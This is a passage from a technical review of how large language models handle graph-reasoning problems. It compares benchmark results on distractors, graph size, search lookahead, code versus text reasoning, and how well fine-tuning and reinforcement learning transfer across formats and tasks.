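Llama's resilience depends heavily on the papers' text. After fine-tuning, it scored 67% on Cora when given only a paper's own text and 85% when also given papers up to two links away. Removing every link should therefore lower its score by about 18 points. Llama models without fine-tuning scored near chance when the text was removed and only node numbers were left.

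A model that ignores the graph is unaffected by noise in it. Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, found something close to this when they asked six models to identify people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from graphs of activity in 116 brain regions. Altering the graph around clinically important regions changed the models' predictions no more than altering it around random regions. Region names, number formats and prompt framing did change the predictions, but did not make them better at separating patients from controls. The links may contain too little information for this diagnosis, but a test that only counted changed answers would have made these models look robust to damaged edges.

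### Training, filtering and repair

Training on distractors can work very well, at least against distractors of the same kind. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with solutions of up to 15 steps. They then tested each copy with and without distractors, on familiar lengths and on longer solutions of 16 to 22 steps. The table gives the percentage of solutions with every step right:

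| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps: clean | With distractors | 16 to 22 steps: clean | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Moderate number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

On problems with solution lengths seen in training, distractors lowered the model's score by 46 points when it had trained on problems without them, but by only 4 points when it had trained with many. Training with many distractors did not lower its score on problems without them. Problems with longer solutions remained hard even without distractors. On long problems with distractors, a search that used a second model to score partial solutions raised the best result from 18.6% to 24.2%.

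This robustness may not carry over to other kinds of noise. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested models on 11 datasets with random documents, irrelevant chat histories and misleading passages, and found that neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning made them reliably robust. Rewarding models during training for identifying helpful information worked better.

Another approach is to filter out distractors before the model starts to reason. In the Path-of-Thoughts study, GPT-4o scored 61.9% on family stories with the path search and 50.7% without it. On spatial stories, the search added 4 points for three-step questions and 10 points for ten-step ones. The stories had no added noise, and the search program also did part of the reasoning by putting the relevant steps in order. The method helped GPT-5 little at medium reasoning effort, where it scored 83.7% on the ten-step questions, compared with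 82.0% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. At minimal effort, the scores were 68.9% and 60.5%.

*DAGGER* gets a similar benefit without a search program by training a model to write out which quantities depend on which before calculating. The model saw few distractors in training, an average of 0.21 per problem, compared with 2.7 in the test problems. It was about as accurate as reasoning models and used 89% fewer tokens. Just telling a model to build the graph first helps less. On NLGraph, that instruction raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on cycles from 66.8% to 72.4% but did not help with Hamilton paths.

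Filtering can't restore a missing edge. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) studies knowledge graphs that software extracted from text, where "butterfly" and "adult butterflies" can end up as separate nodes with no link. Its system has an LLM choose which edges to follow and also adds temporary links between nodes with similar meanings. These links raised accuracy from 32% to 44% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and from 53% to 58% on HotpotQA, another such set. But a plain text search that used no graph scored higher on HotpotQA, at 62%.

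## Graph size, path length and the use of code

Larger graphs, like distractors, make a prompt longer. They also make the problem harder, as in LLM4DyG, so a lower score isn't brittleness. But a model might have a correct method and still lose its place in a long list of edges. Several recent studies try to distinguish this error from the lack of a correct method.

The text needed to describe a graph grows quickly with its size. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* estimates that a graph with as many edges as nodes takes about 1,000 tokens at 100 nodes and 117,000 at 10,000. A 1,000-node graph with a quarter of all possible edges takes about 752,000. The number of possible paths grows even faster. If every pair of nodes is joined, there are 16 paths between two nodes in a 5-node graph and 109,601 in a 10-node graph. A model following a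 good algorithm doesn't have to list them all, but it must keep track of which nodes it has visited, and it can make a mistake at each update.

If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, that gives 85% over 16 steps, 72% over 32 and 37% over 100.

Real errors don't follow this formula closely. They tend to cluster in certain graphs, as in Podstawski's tests. A model may also notice a mistake and fix it, and some mistakes are harmless, such as overlooking an edge on a route that leads nowhere. $p$ is also unlikely to stay constant, because finding one edge among 1,000 is harder than finding one among ten. The formula is still useful as a baseline. With a constant $p$, the number of steps has to grow 22-fold for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%. A much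 steeper fall suggests each step becomes less reliable as the problem grows.

### How far ahead a model has to look

The number of nodes in a graph is a poor measure of how much searching a question requires. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave newer models the hard connectivity questions from NLGraph and asked for the whole path. OpenAI's o3-mini got 99% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 96%, but these graphs have so many edges that the average path is less than two edges long.

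They measure difficulty in two other ways. The number of *branches* is the number of edges leading out of the start node. *Lookahead* is the number of rounds of breadth-first search it takes to find out which of those edges to follow. Here is a simplified version of their example, in which each edge points from its first node to its second:

```
(4, 1), (3, 6), (5, 4), (5, 3)
Is there a path from 5 to 6?
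```

Node 5 has two branches. The first round of search reaches nodes 4 and 3, which isn't enough to show which branch to take. The second round reaches nodes 1 and 6. The search reaches node 6 through node 3, so the lookahead is 2.

Their own graphs have 2 to 16 branches and lookaheads from 2 to 800, with exactly one path to the goal and random node numbers. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to zero at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. R1 and o3-mini reached zero at longer lookaheads than the non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The full o3 model, which they tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. The collapse is clear, but its exact shape is uncertain because there were only ten graphs for each combination.

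The number of steps that the model must get right depends mainly on the length of the correct path, because overlooking an edge on a wrong branch does no harm. But extra branches make the edge list longer. With 16 branches and a lookahead of 100, the graph has at least 1,600 nodes. So the earlier collapse probably means that each lookup became less reliable in a longer list.

The reasoning models rarely reached the length limit, and they wrote less as the lookahead increased, so running out of tokens doesn't explain their failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of R1's failed attempts on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 of them, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of these it overlooked an edge partway along, and in the other 5 it missed a whole branch at the start, then usually followed the wrong branch correctly to its end. In the remaining 20 attempts R1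 gave an incorrect path, and 16 of those paths contained an invented edge.

They also tested chains of up to 1,536 edges, which need no search because every node has only one way forward. Models did much better on these than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still dropped quickly on the longest chains. When the prompt listed the edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect.

Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as further evidence that reasoning, not the token limit, limits the models' performance. The result does show that a model can read and reproduce a chain that long. But an ordered list also removes most of the reasoning, because the model can copy the answer from it. The models couldn't reliably find hundreds of edges, one after another, in a shuffled list. The GPT-3.5 experiments showed the same sensitivity to edge order on a much smaller scale.

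Wording also affected accuracy. Another test replaced each node with a nonsense adjective and each edge with a statement that anyone with one quality also has another. The models only had to name the next step, which is easier than giving the whole path, but R1 and o3 still started to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. With two or four branches, accuracy levelled off near random guessing. The longer text is a likely cause, since the underlying graphs were the same.

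In one large knowledge graph, and in a pool of 24 other real datasets, about 99% of node pairs need a lookahead of 100 or less, and most are much easier than that. But people don't choose their questions by picking two nodes at random, so long searches may be more or less common in practice.

### Real graphs of up to 160 nodes

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used more varied tasks in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. Their benchmark, GrAlgoBench, has 2,700 graphs cut from real networks of roads, flights, co-authors and web pages. Its nine tasks fall into three groups. Enumeration tasks, such as finding the highest degree, require checking every candidate. Exploration tasks, such as counting the nodes within $k$ steps, require search. "Intuition" tasks, such as finding the weight of a minimum spanning tree, suit greedy algorithms, which take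 the best-looking option at each step.

Each model answered every question several times. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The first percentage counts a question as correct if any attempt was right, and the second only if the most common answer was right:

| Nodes | Enumeration | Exploration | Intuition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31–50 | 78 / 59 | 67 / 50 | 59 / 39 | 68 / 49 |
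| 51–80 | 54 / 43 | 50 / 40 | 43 / 31 | 49 / 38 |
| 81–120 | 68 / 51 | 33 / 18 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 28 |
| 121–160 | 48 / 28 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 4 | 24 / 14 |

Enumeration scores fell least overall, and rose between the second and third rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested only on the two largest sizes, averaged 61 / 45 and then 50 / 36. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the scoring. A spanning tree for 140 nodes has 139 edges, and one wrong edge usually changes the total weight, whereas a model can miss many edges and still find the node with the most edges.

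As these graphs grow, the prompts get longer and the problems get harder, so Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the node names while keeping each graph the same. Each of the 50 graphs had 80 nodes and 200 edges, and the prompts ran from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. When the task was to find the triangle with the highest total weight, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 22%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 68% to 10%.

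This shows brittleness, but to an extreme form of relabelling. With 200 edges in 64,000 tokens, each node name must be more than 100 tokens long, and a model that writes out its reasoning has to repeat these names or invent abbreviations for them. Padding the prompt with unrelated material, as *GraphNIAH* does, would test the effect of prompt length without making every node harder to refer to.

o3-mini labelled the errors in failed answers, and three postgraduate students checked a sample. For Qwen3 32B, choosing an unsuitable algorithm accounted for less than 6% on exploration and intuition tasks. Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm accounted for 35% and 49% respectively, often because the model skipped an item or failed to update its record, and recalling the graph incorrectly accounted for more than 21% on both. The model therefore usually chose a suitable algorithm but lost track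 of the details, much as R1 did on the long paths.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that reasoning models waste effort checking their own work. In most of the tasks they analysed for QwQ 32B, fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier mistake. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because some checks are on correct steps, where there is no mistake to find. The model rarely went on for long after reaching the right answer, which typically appeared at least 88% of the way through the response.

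Writing and running code removed most of the difficulty. On spanning tree problems with 121 to 160 nodes, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini all scored zero when they reasoned in text. When they used code, at least one attempt was right on 88%, 92% and 100% of the questions, respectively.

### From 10 nodes to 10,000

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares text and code on much larger graphs. Its benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks built from 40 classical graph problems and 60 exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Some tasks combine up to four of these, such as finding a particular part of the graph and then its diameter. An LLM wrote most of the material. People tested the programs that compute the answers, and about a fifth of the programs needed correction.

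Every task comes in four sizes and three modes. In text mode, the model reads the graph in the prompt and works out the answer in words. In inline code mode, the graph is still in the prompt but the model writes a program. In file mode, the model also writes a program, but the prompt gives only the location of a file containing the graph. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over six families of models:

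| Nodes | Text | Code, graph in prompt | Code, graph in file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |

(Averaging over individual models gives lower scores, such as 58.6% falling to 7.4% in text mode, because the weaker Llama and Qwen models then count for more.)

These figures exaggerate the decline in reasoning. GraphGym's own programs could not generate every graph within ten minutes, so only 118 of the 202 tasks exist at 10,000 nodes. The headline scores appear to count the missing tasks as wrong. With two wordings per task, 18, 32 and 168 questions are missing at the three larger sizes. Four of the models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, have exactly those numbers of file-mode errors, and several others differ by only one.

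Dividing the file-mode averages by the share of questions that exist at each graph size gives roughly 78%, 78%, 78% and 79%. The adjusted averages show no visible decline with size, although the tasks that remain at 10,000 nodes are slightly easier. The paper instead attributes the decline in the original averages to programs that ran past a 60-second limit, and timeouts, like missing questions, have nothing to do with reasoning.

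Context windows, the limits on how much text a model can process at once, explain much of the fall in text mode. DeepSeek-V3.2 can take about 131,000 tokens. The published error counts allow a rough breakdown of its 404 text questions at each size:

| Nodes | Never generated | Too long or otherwise unanswered | Answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 404 | 83% |
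| 100 | 18 | 6 | 380 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 32 | about 135 | about 237 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 168 | about 150 | about 85 | 56% |

The drop in accuracy from 83% to 57% is real, because almost none of the 100-node questions were missing or unanswered. On larger graphs, accuracy on the answered questions barely changes. But only the sparsest graphs still fit in the prompt at 10,000 nodes, so the similar scores don't show that graphs of that size are as easy as 100-node graphs.

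Formatting and output limits probably lowered some models' scores as well. Responses were usually limited to 8,192 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 35% on 100-node graphs in text mode. Qwen2.5 72B scored lower overall than the 7B version (12.7% against 16.2%). In a related test, the paper attributes a similar reversal to the larger model's wordier replies, which fitted the required answer format less well.

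### Misreading or poor reasoning?

Putting the graph in the prompt instead of a file made no difference at 10 nodes but lowered the score by 22 points at 100 nodes. Misreading the graph can't be the direct reason. The main score for graphs in the prompt depends only on the function that solves the problem, and the scoring program runs that function on its own copy of the graph, so a model could get full marks without reading the edges in the prompt.

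Many models tried to copy the whole graph into their program. By the paper's estimates, a 100-node graph with a quarter of its possible edges takes almost 8,000 tokens, nearly the entire response limit.

A stress test of six models on 12 tasks supports this explanation. The graphs were large enough to fill a set share of each model's context window. With the window almost full, DeepSeek-R1 still got 50% right in inline mode because it often wrote only the solving function. Gemma 4 31B scored zero even with the window a quarter full, because it kept copying edges until its output was cut off. In file mode, Gemma scored 75% on the same graphs. Each score is based on only 24 questions, but a difference that large is not due to chance.

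GraphGym also checked whether the copies were correct. On average, 54.5% of the models' programs contained an exact copy of the graph, ranging from 14.7% for Qwen2.5 7B to 88.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The solving function was right on 39.0% of inline questions, but both the function and the copy were right on only 24.5%. So more than a third of the correct functions came with a wrong or missing graph, and those programs would have failed in ordinary use.

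The 54.5% isn't a pure measure of reading ability, because a model that chose not to copy the graph also counts as a failure. (There is a further oddity in the data: Gemma's combined score is higher than its score for the function alone, which should be impossible if both cover the same questions.)

File mode shows problem-solving ability most clearly, because the model never has to read the graph. Average accuracy fell from 74.1% on single problems to 52.9% when four were combined. Accuracy also varied with the source of the problem. On 10-node graphs, the best model on classical problems in code got 97.8% right, probably helped by graph libraries that already contain the algorithms. Scores on the LeetCode problems ranged from 72.5% to 85%.

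The wording of the question made little difference by comparison. Scores were higher when the question named the graph problem than when it disguised the problem as a story, such as planning a delivery route. The gap was 3.5 points in file mode, 2.2 in inline mode and 1.7 in text mode. The paper suggests that code is more sensitive to wording because one misunderstanding can lead the model to call the wrong library function, which makes the whole program fail.

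### Helping the model without code

Code is not always available, and using it doesn't test whether a model can follow an algorithm on its own. In *GTA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works only in language. The agent chooses a suitable graph format and breaks the solution into parts to make each step easier. They also developed GT Bench, which has 24 classical problems on graphs of 6 to 60 nodes, each written as prose, structured text, an adjacency matrix and an adjacency list.

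The best format depended on the task and the model. On connectivity in sparse graphs, average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% across the four formats. Over the whole benchmark, the differences between formats were smaller, from 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 9.2 for QwQ 32B. Giving a model all four formats at once lowered accuracy, in GPT-4o's case from 47.6% with its best format to 40.3%. Scores on GrAlgoBench, by contrast, were similar across the four formats it tested. That benchmark used different formats and averages over fewer tasks, so opposite format effects could cancel out.

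The agent, called GTA, has four parts. A selector picks the format, a generator writes a general plan, a decomposer turns the plan into specific steps, and an executor carries them out. All four use Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft, and the executor's copy is unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained the selector and the decomposer using data on which formats and steps had led to correct answers.

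| System | Easy questions | Hard questions | NLGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone | 53.5 | 33.0 | 80.2 |
| GTA without the selector | 58.2 | 36.1 | 83.5 |
| GTA without the plan and steps | 62.1 | 37.7 | 85.0 |
| Full GTA | 69.1 | 41.5 | 89.4 |

Both parts helped, and choosing the format helped more. The gain on NLGraph is encouraging because GTA had no training on it. The best of the other agents scored 63.2% on the easy questions, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because GTA's components had trained on GT Bench problems. The decomposer also sees the graph, so it may solve part of the problem before the unchanged model starts.

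With DeepSeek-R1 as the executor, GTA raised accuracy on hard questions from 64.1% to 72.2% but made no difference on easy ones, where R1 already scored 96%. As graphs grew, GTA's accuracy stayed fairly steady on easy problems. On hard problems, it fell less steeply than that of Phi-4 alone but more steeply than that of QwQ 32B, a stronger model, without an agent. Writing code is still far more accurate on problems that a program can solve. Xu and colleagues cite one code-writing method that scored between 92.7% and 99.9% on five earlier benchmarks.

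Another remedy is to train the model on graph problems, and GraphGym tested two models trained this way. GraphWiz, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to solve graph problems in text, improved on classical problems but not on those from LeetCode. Its gains on combined tasks appeared only on graphs with 10 nodes, where prompts were about as long as those in its training data. GCoder, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to write graph programs, did substantially worse than the untrained model at every graph size. This result may not apply to the original GCoder, because GraphGym trained its own copy and describes only supervised fine-tuning, while the original also learned from compiler feedback.

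## Fine-tuning on one format: GraphInstruct and NLGift

GraphWiz and GCoder did poorly on GraphGym partly because its questions differed from their training data. Most models of this kind learn by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce the answers in a set of examples. If all the examples describe graphs the same way, a high score on similar questions can't show whether the model has learned to read graphs or only that kind of description.

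### Seventeen tasks in one format

*GraphInstruct* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a program that generates graph questions for training and testing. It covers 21 tasks, from listing a node's neighbours to finding the maximum flow (the most that can pass from one node to another when each edge has a limited capacity). The program writes each graph as an edge list, an adjacency table or an adjacency list written in sentences, such as "Node 8 is connected to nodes 1, 5, 4, 0." Node names are whole numbers or random letters such as XRT. The graphs have 5 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 25 or 26 to 35 nodes.

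(The *GraphWiz* project trained its models on a different dataset that is also called GraphInstruct, with over 72,500 training samples and only nine tasks.)

The first version of the paper, from 2024, used the benchmark to train GraphLM, starting from the 2023 chat model Vicuna 7B. GraphLM learned 17 of the 21 tasks from small graphs, always with the sentence format and numbered nodes, and its training examples gave only final answers. Luo and colleagues then changed the format or the names. These are some of its accuracies in percent:

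| Task | Format | Node names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Sentences (as in training) | Numbers (as in training) | 99 |
| Degree | Adjacency table | Numbers | 63 |
| Degree | Edge list | Numbers | 38 |
| Degree | Sentences | Random letters | 54 |

The paper shows GraphLM's degree score in the trained format only as a bar in a chart. The score was probably well above 63%, since a node's degree is just the length of its list of neighbours. However, GraphLM had to give the degree without writing the list first.

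Luo and colleagues conclude that GraphLM keeps much of its ability when the format changes, because it still beats Vicuna. That result means the training still helped in a new format, but the same scores also suggest that GraphLM lost a good part of what it had learned. The drop from its scores on the trained format shows how far its skill depended on the familiar text.

The drop on edge lists doesn't measure poor transfer alone, because finding a degree takes more steps in that format. The adjacency table avoids this problem, since it groups neighbours by node as the sentences do. Luo and colleagues would have needed a third model, trained on edge lists, to separate the difficulty of the format from poor transfer.

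### Four unseen tasks

GraphLM did worse on the four tasks left out of its training:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna 7B | GraphLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Cycle | 47 | 22 | 46 |
| Clustering coefficient | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Euler path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GraphLM's jump on cycles may simply mean that it learned to give a readable answer. The question is yes/no, so always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. Vicuna scored only 22%, so many of its replies must have been unusable. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with GraphWiz's base model, which often left out the answer tags that the scoring program needed.

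No model, including GPT-3.5, found an Euler path, which uses every edge exactly once, so that row provides little evidence about transfer. The clustering coefficient is more informative. It is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are joined by an edge. In the five-node graph from the first section, node 1 has three pairs of neighbours and only 2-3 is an edge, so its coefficient is 1/3. GraphLM was trained to list neighbours and check edges, which are the main steps in the calculation. But the question doesn't define the term, and GraphLM had learned to answer without intermediate steps, so it may have failed because it didn't know what to calculate or because it couldn't work through the calculation before answering.

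The revised paper, which Luo and colleagues published in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, replaces GraphLM with GraphSolver, based on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The default training format and the four held-out tasks did not change. GraphSolver was trained on 800 samples per task, each with at most 15 nodes, and performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on several classic tasks.

### Right answers without right steps

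To teach reasoning as well as answers, Luo and colleagues trained a second model, GraphLM+, on worked solutions. A solution for depth-first search repeats phrases like "Visit node 9. Neighbors of node 9:" for every node, and only the numbers carry information about the graph. Ordinary fine-tuning would reward the model for predicting every word equally. GraphLM+ instead minimised a loss that can be written as

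$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the solution, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. For node names, $m_t$ is always 1. For unimportant words it is 0 with probability 0.8, so most of them stay visible to the model but don't count towards the loss.

Luo and colleagues tested the models with a worked example and a chain of thought, then checked 100 solutions per task by hand. This table compares GraphLM+ with a copy trained without the steps:

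| Task | No steps: right answers | Right steps | GraphLM+: right answers | Right steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 21 | 1 | 92 | 90 |
| Predecessors | 9 | 4 | 31 | 30 |
| Depth-first search | 5 | 0 | 40 | 21 |

The model trained without reasoning steps gave the correct number of common neighbours for two nodes 21 times, but its derivation was correct in only one of those cases. In a small graph the answer is a small number, so many of the other 20 correct answers could be lucky guesses.

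GraphLM+ also made mistakes in its steps. In one depth-first search, it wrote that node 0 had neighbours 6, 2 and 8, when the correct list was 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then moved to node 8, which is a neighbour, and gave a valid order. Luo and colleagues found that the errors in all 19 correct answers with faulty steps were harmless in this way.

The test favours GraphLM+ because it required the kind of written solution that only GraphLM+ had been trained to produce. All three tasks were also among the 17 that GraphLM was trained on, so the gains show that training on steps helps with familiar tasks but don't show whether it helps with new ones.

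### A fairer measure of transfer

*NLGift*, a benchmark that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, introduced, includes the third model that the GraphLM tests lacked. It has 37,000 problems and tests five kinds of shift between training and testing:

- wording: an edge list, an adjacency list, letters joined by arrows, or friendships between named people
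- edge weights: small whole numbers, large ones, or decimals
- structure: 3 to 10 nodes or 11 to 25, two ways of generating random graphs, and few or many triangles
- task: connectivity, shortest path, topological sort or maximum flow
- real-world use: training on graph problems, then answering ordinary questions that only implicitly involve a network

For each shift, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on one kind of problem and tested them on another. They call a transfer significant if the trained model beats the untrained one with $p < 0.01$. A stricter standard uses the *performance gap recovered*,

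$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{transfer}} - A_0}{A_{\text{matched}} - A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the untrained model's accuracy, $A_{\text{transfer}}$ is its accuracy after training on the other kind of problem, and $A_{\text{matched}}$ is its accuracy after training on the kind in the test. Strong recovery means a PGR of at least 0.8. All three accuracies come from the same kind of test, so a format that is harder to read lowers all of them instead of passing for a failure of transfer.

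These are GPT-3.5's accuracies on shortest paths, with one row for each training format:

| Trained on | Edge list | Friendships | Letters | Adjacency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.4 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Edge list | 54.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| Friendships | 42.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| Letters | 47.2 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Adjacency list | 32.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 61.6 |

Training on adjacency lists gave the best score on adjacency lists and the worst on every other format. It raised accuracy on edge lists by 9 points, while training on edge lists raised it by 30.8, so the PGR, the ratio of these gains, is 0.29. It also widened the gap between the best and worst formats from 7 points to 29. This fits Herbst and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning may make a model more sensitive to data structure and syntax. But fine-tuning on one format doesn't always widen the gap, since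 training on edge lists raised all four scores to within 4 points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues used the adjacency list as the default in their other experiments and call it the most robust format because 9 of 12 transfers *to* it were significant. Going by the published accuracies, only 7 of the 12 transfers *from* it were significant, compared with 10 from edge lists. The adjacency list is therefore probably a poor format to train on, although it is a good one to test on.

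### Results across the five shifts

This table counts pairs of training and test conditions across both models. Some counts for weights and structure are based on significance tests recalculated from the published accuracies.

| Shift | Pairs | Significant transfer | Also strong recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 48 | 33 | 10 |
| Edge weights | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Structure | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Task | 24 | 8 | 0 |
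| Real-world use | 16 | 1 | — |

GPT-3.5 transferred to new wording much better than Llama 2 did, with significant transfer in 21 of 24 cases compared with 12 for Llama 2. New edge weights made little difference on shortest paths. On maximum flow, training often produced no real improvement that could transfer. For example, training GPT-3.5 on large whole numbers raised its accuracy on them only from 7.2% to 9.2%. Training on small numbers raised its accuracy on large ones to 9.4%, which gives a PGR of 1.1 but is a gain of only 11 questions in 500.

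Among the structural tests, graph size mattered most. On average, models trained on small graphs recovered less than 60% of the possible gain on large ones. In the worst case, Llama 2 sorted 2.2% of large graphs correctly after training on small ones and 34.4% after training on large ones. Both versions were tested on the same large graphs, so the greater difficulty of large graphs can't explain the difference.

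Transfer between tasks was weak and sometimes negative. Training on connectivity cut Llama 2's accuracy on topological sorting from 14.8% to 3.8%, though it raised GPT-3.5's from 27.0% to 36.8%. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help. Only 1 of GPT-3.5's 12 transfers was significant with examples, compared with 5 without them.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed all four tasks in one training set, and accuracy on shortest paths fell by up to 43%. However, they kept the total at 500 examples, so every example of another task replaced a shortest-path one. The fall could come from having fewer shortest-path examples rather than from interference between tasks.

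The real-world tests used four existing datasets. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions that require several facts, and ExplaGraphs asks whether one argument supports or counters another. Knowledge Crosswords has multiple-choice questions about linked facts, and Proscript asks for the steps of an everyday activity in a sensible order. GPT-3.5 scored as follows:

| Training | StrategyQA | ExplaGraphs | Knowledge Crosswords | Proscript |
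|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 84.5 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
| Related graph tasks | 66.9 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 46.7 |
| All graph tasks | 67.8 | 77.4 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| The real dataset | 78.4 | 94.6 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

Across both models, graph training lowered the score in 11 of 16 cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that training on artificial graph problems helps with real ones. The result counts against a common justification for such training, but it is weak evidence about reading graphs because none of these questions included a written-out graph. The two question-answering datasets also came without supporting facts, so a model needed general knowledge that shortest-path exercises could not teach.

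### Three attempted remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to improve transfer in Llama 2. They added 200 samples of code to the training data, either general or related to graphs. They replaced their rule-generated solutions with correct ones written by GPT-3.5. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. The table gives accuracy in percent and then average PGR:

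| Remedy | Change of size | Change of task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 0.89 | 40.1 / 0.43 |
| General code | 45.6 / 0.84 | 38.4 / 0.81 |
| Graph code | 33.2 / 0.90 | 35.1 / 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5's solutions | 36.2 / 0.79 | 39.0 / 0.79 |
| DPO | 4.7 / 1.68 | 32.9 / 1.33 |

Every remedy lowered average accuracy on both shifts. DPO had the highest recovery because PGR is a ratio of two gains, which can be large even when both gains are tiny. A model that is right 4.7% of the time hasn't learned to handle graphs of different sizes in any useful sense. PGR therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracies, as consistency does.

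Zhang and colleagues still consider DPO the most promising of the three, partly because it did best on two of the real-world datasets. It scored 48.9% on Proscript, against 45.5% with no remedy, while the other two fell below 30%. On StrategyQA it scored 55.9% against 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

### Reinforcement learning

The same group later tried a different kind of training on newer models. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on connectivity and shortest paths using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same question. One version of the reward also checked the written steps and deducted two points for invented edges. On the graph problems themselves, fine-tuning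 raised Qwen's score from 36.0% to 70.0%, and adding GRPO with the step-checking reward raised it to 96.7%.

On eight real-world tests, the gains depend on how one averages. The paper averages percentage changes, while the first two columns below average the scores themselves:

| Training | Qwen: average score | Llama: average score | Qwen: average change | Llama: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
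| None | 46.1 | 45.3 | — | — |
| Fine-tuning | 44.6 | 40.5 | +10.6% | +6.5% |
| GRPO only | 46.7 | 46.0 | −0.4% | +16.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 41.9 | 40.7 | +2.0% | +36.5% |

Llama's average score fell, despite its 36.5% improvement. That figure is positive because Llama's accuracy on a planning puzzle with toy blocks rose from 7.4% to 37.0%, a 400% increase that outweighs five losses on other tasks. A more useful result is that GRPO alone avoided most of the damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut Qwen's score on Knowledge Crosswords from 50.4% to 26.8%, while GRPO without fine-tuning left it at 49.2%.

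Training may transfer better when its material is closer to the target task. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on rule-generated questions about fictional worlds improved performance on every real-world benchmark tested. The benchmarks require combining several facts, as the training questions do, whereas a shortest-path problem resembles them only loosely. Training on real questions from the benchmarks' domain still worked better. *G1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning on 50 graph tasks, also reports transfer to new tasks and new ways of writing a graph.

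### Newer models with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can carry over to unfamiliar graphs when the format stays the same. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate 12 properties of a graph, such as its diameter and number of triangles. The models were trained on two families of random graphs and tested on a third. They transferred better with adjacency lists, where their estimates explained 47% to 80% of the variation between graphs, than with edge lists, where they explained 6% to 56%. Each model read the same format in training and testing, so these results don't show whether a model can switch formats.

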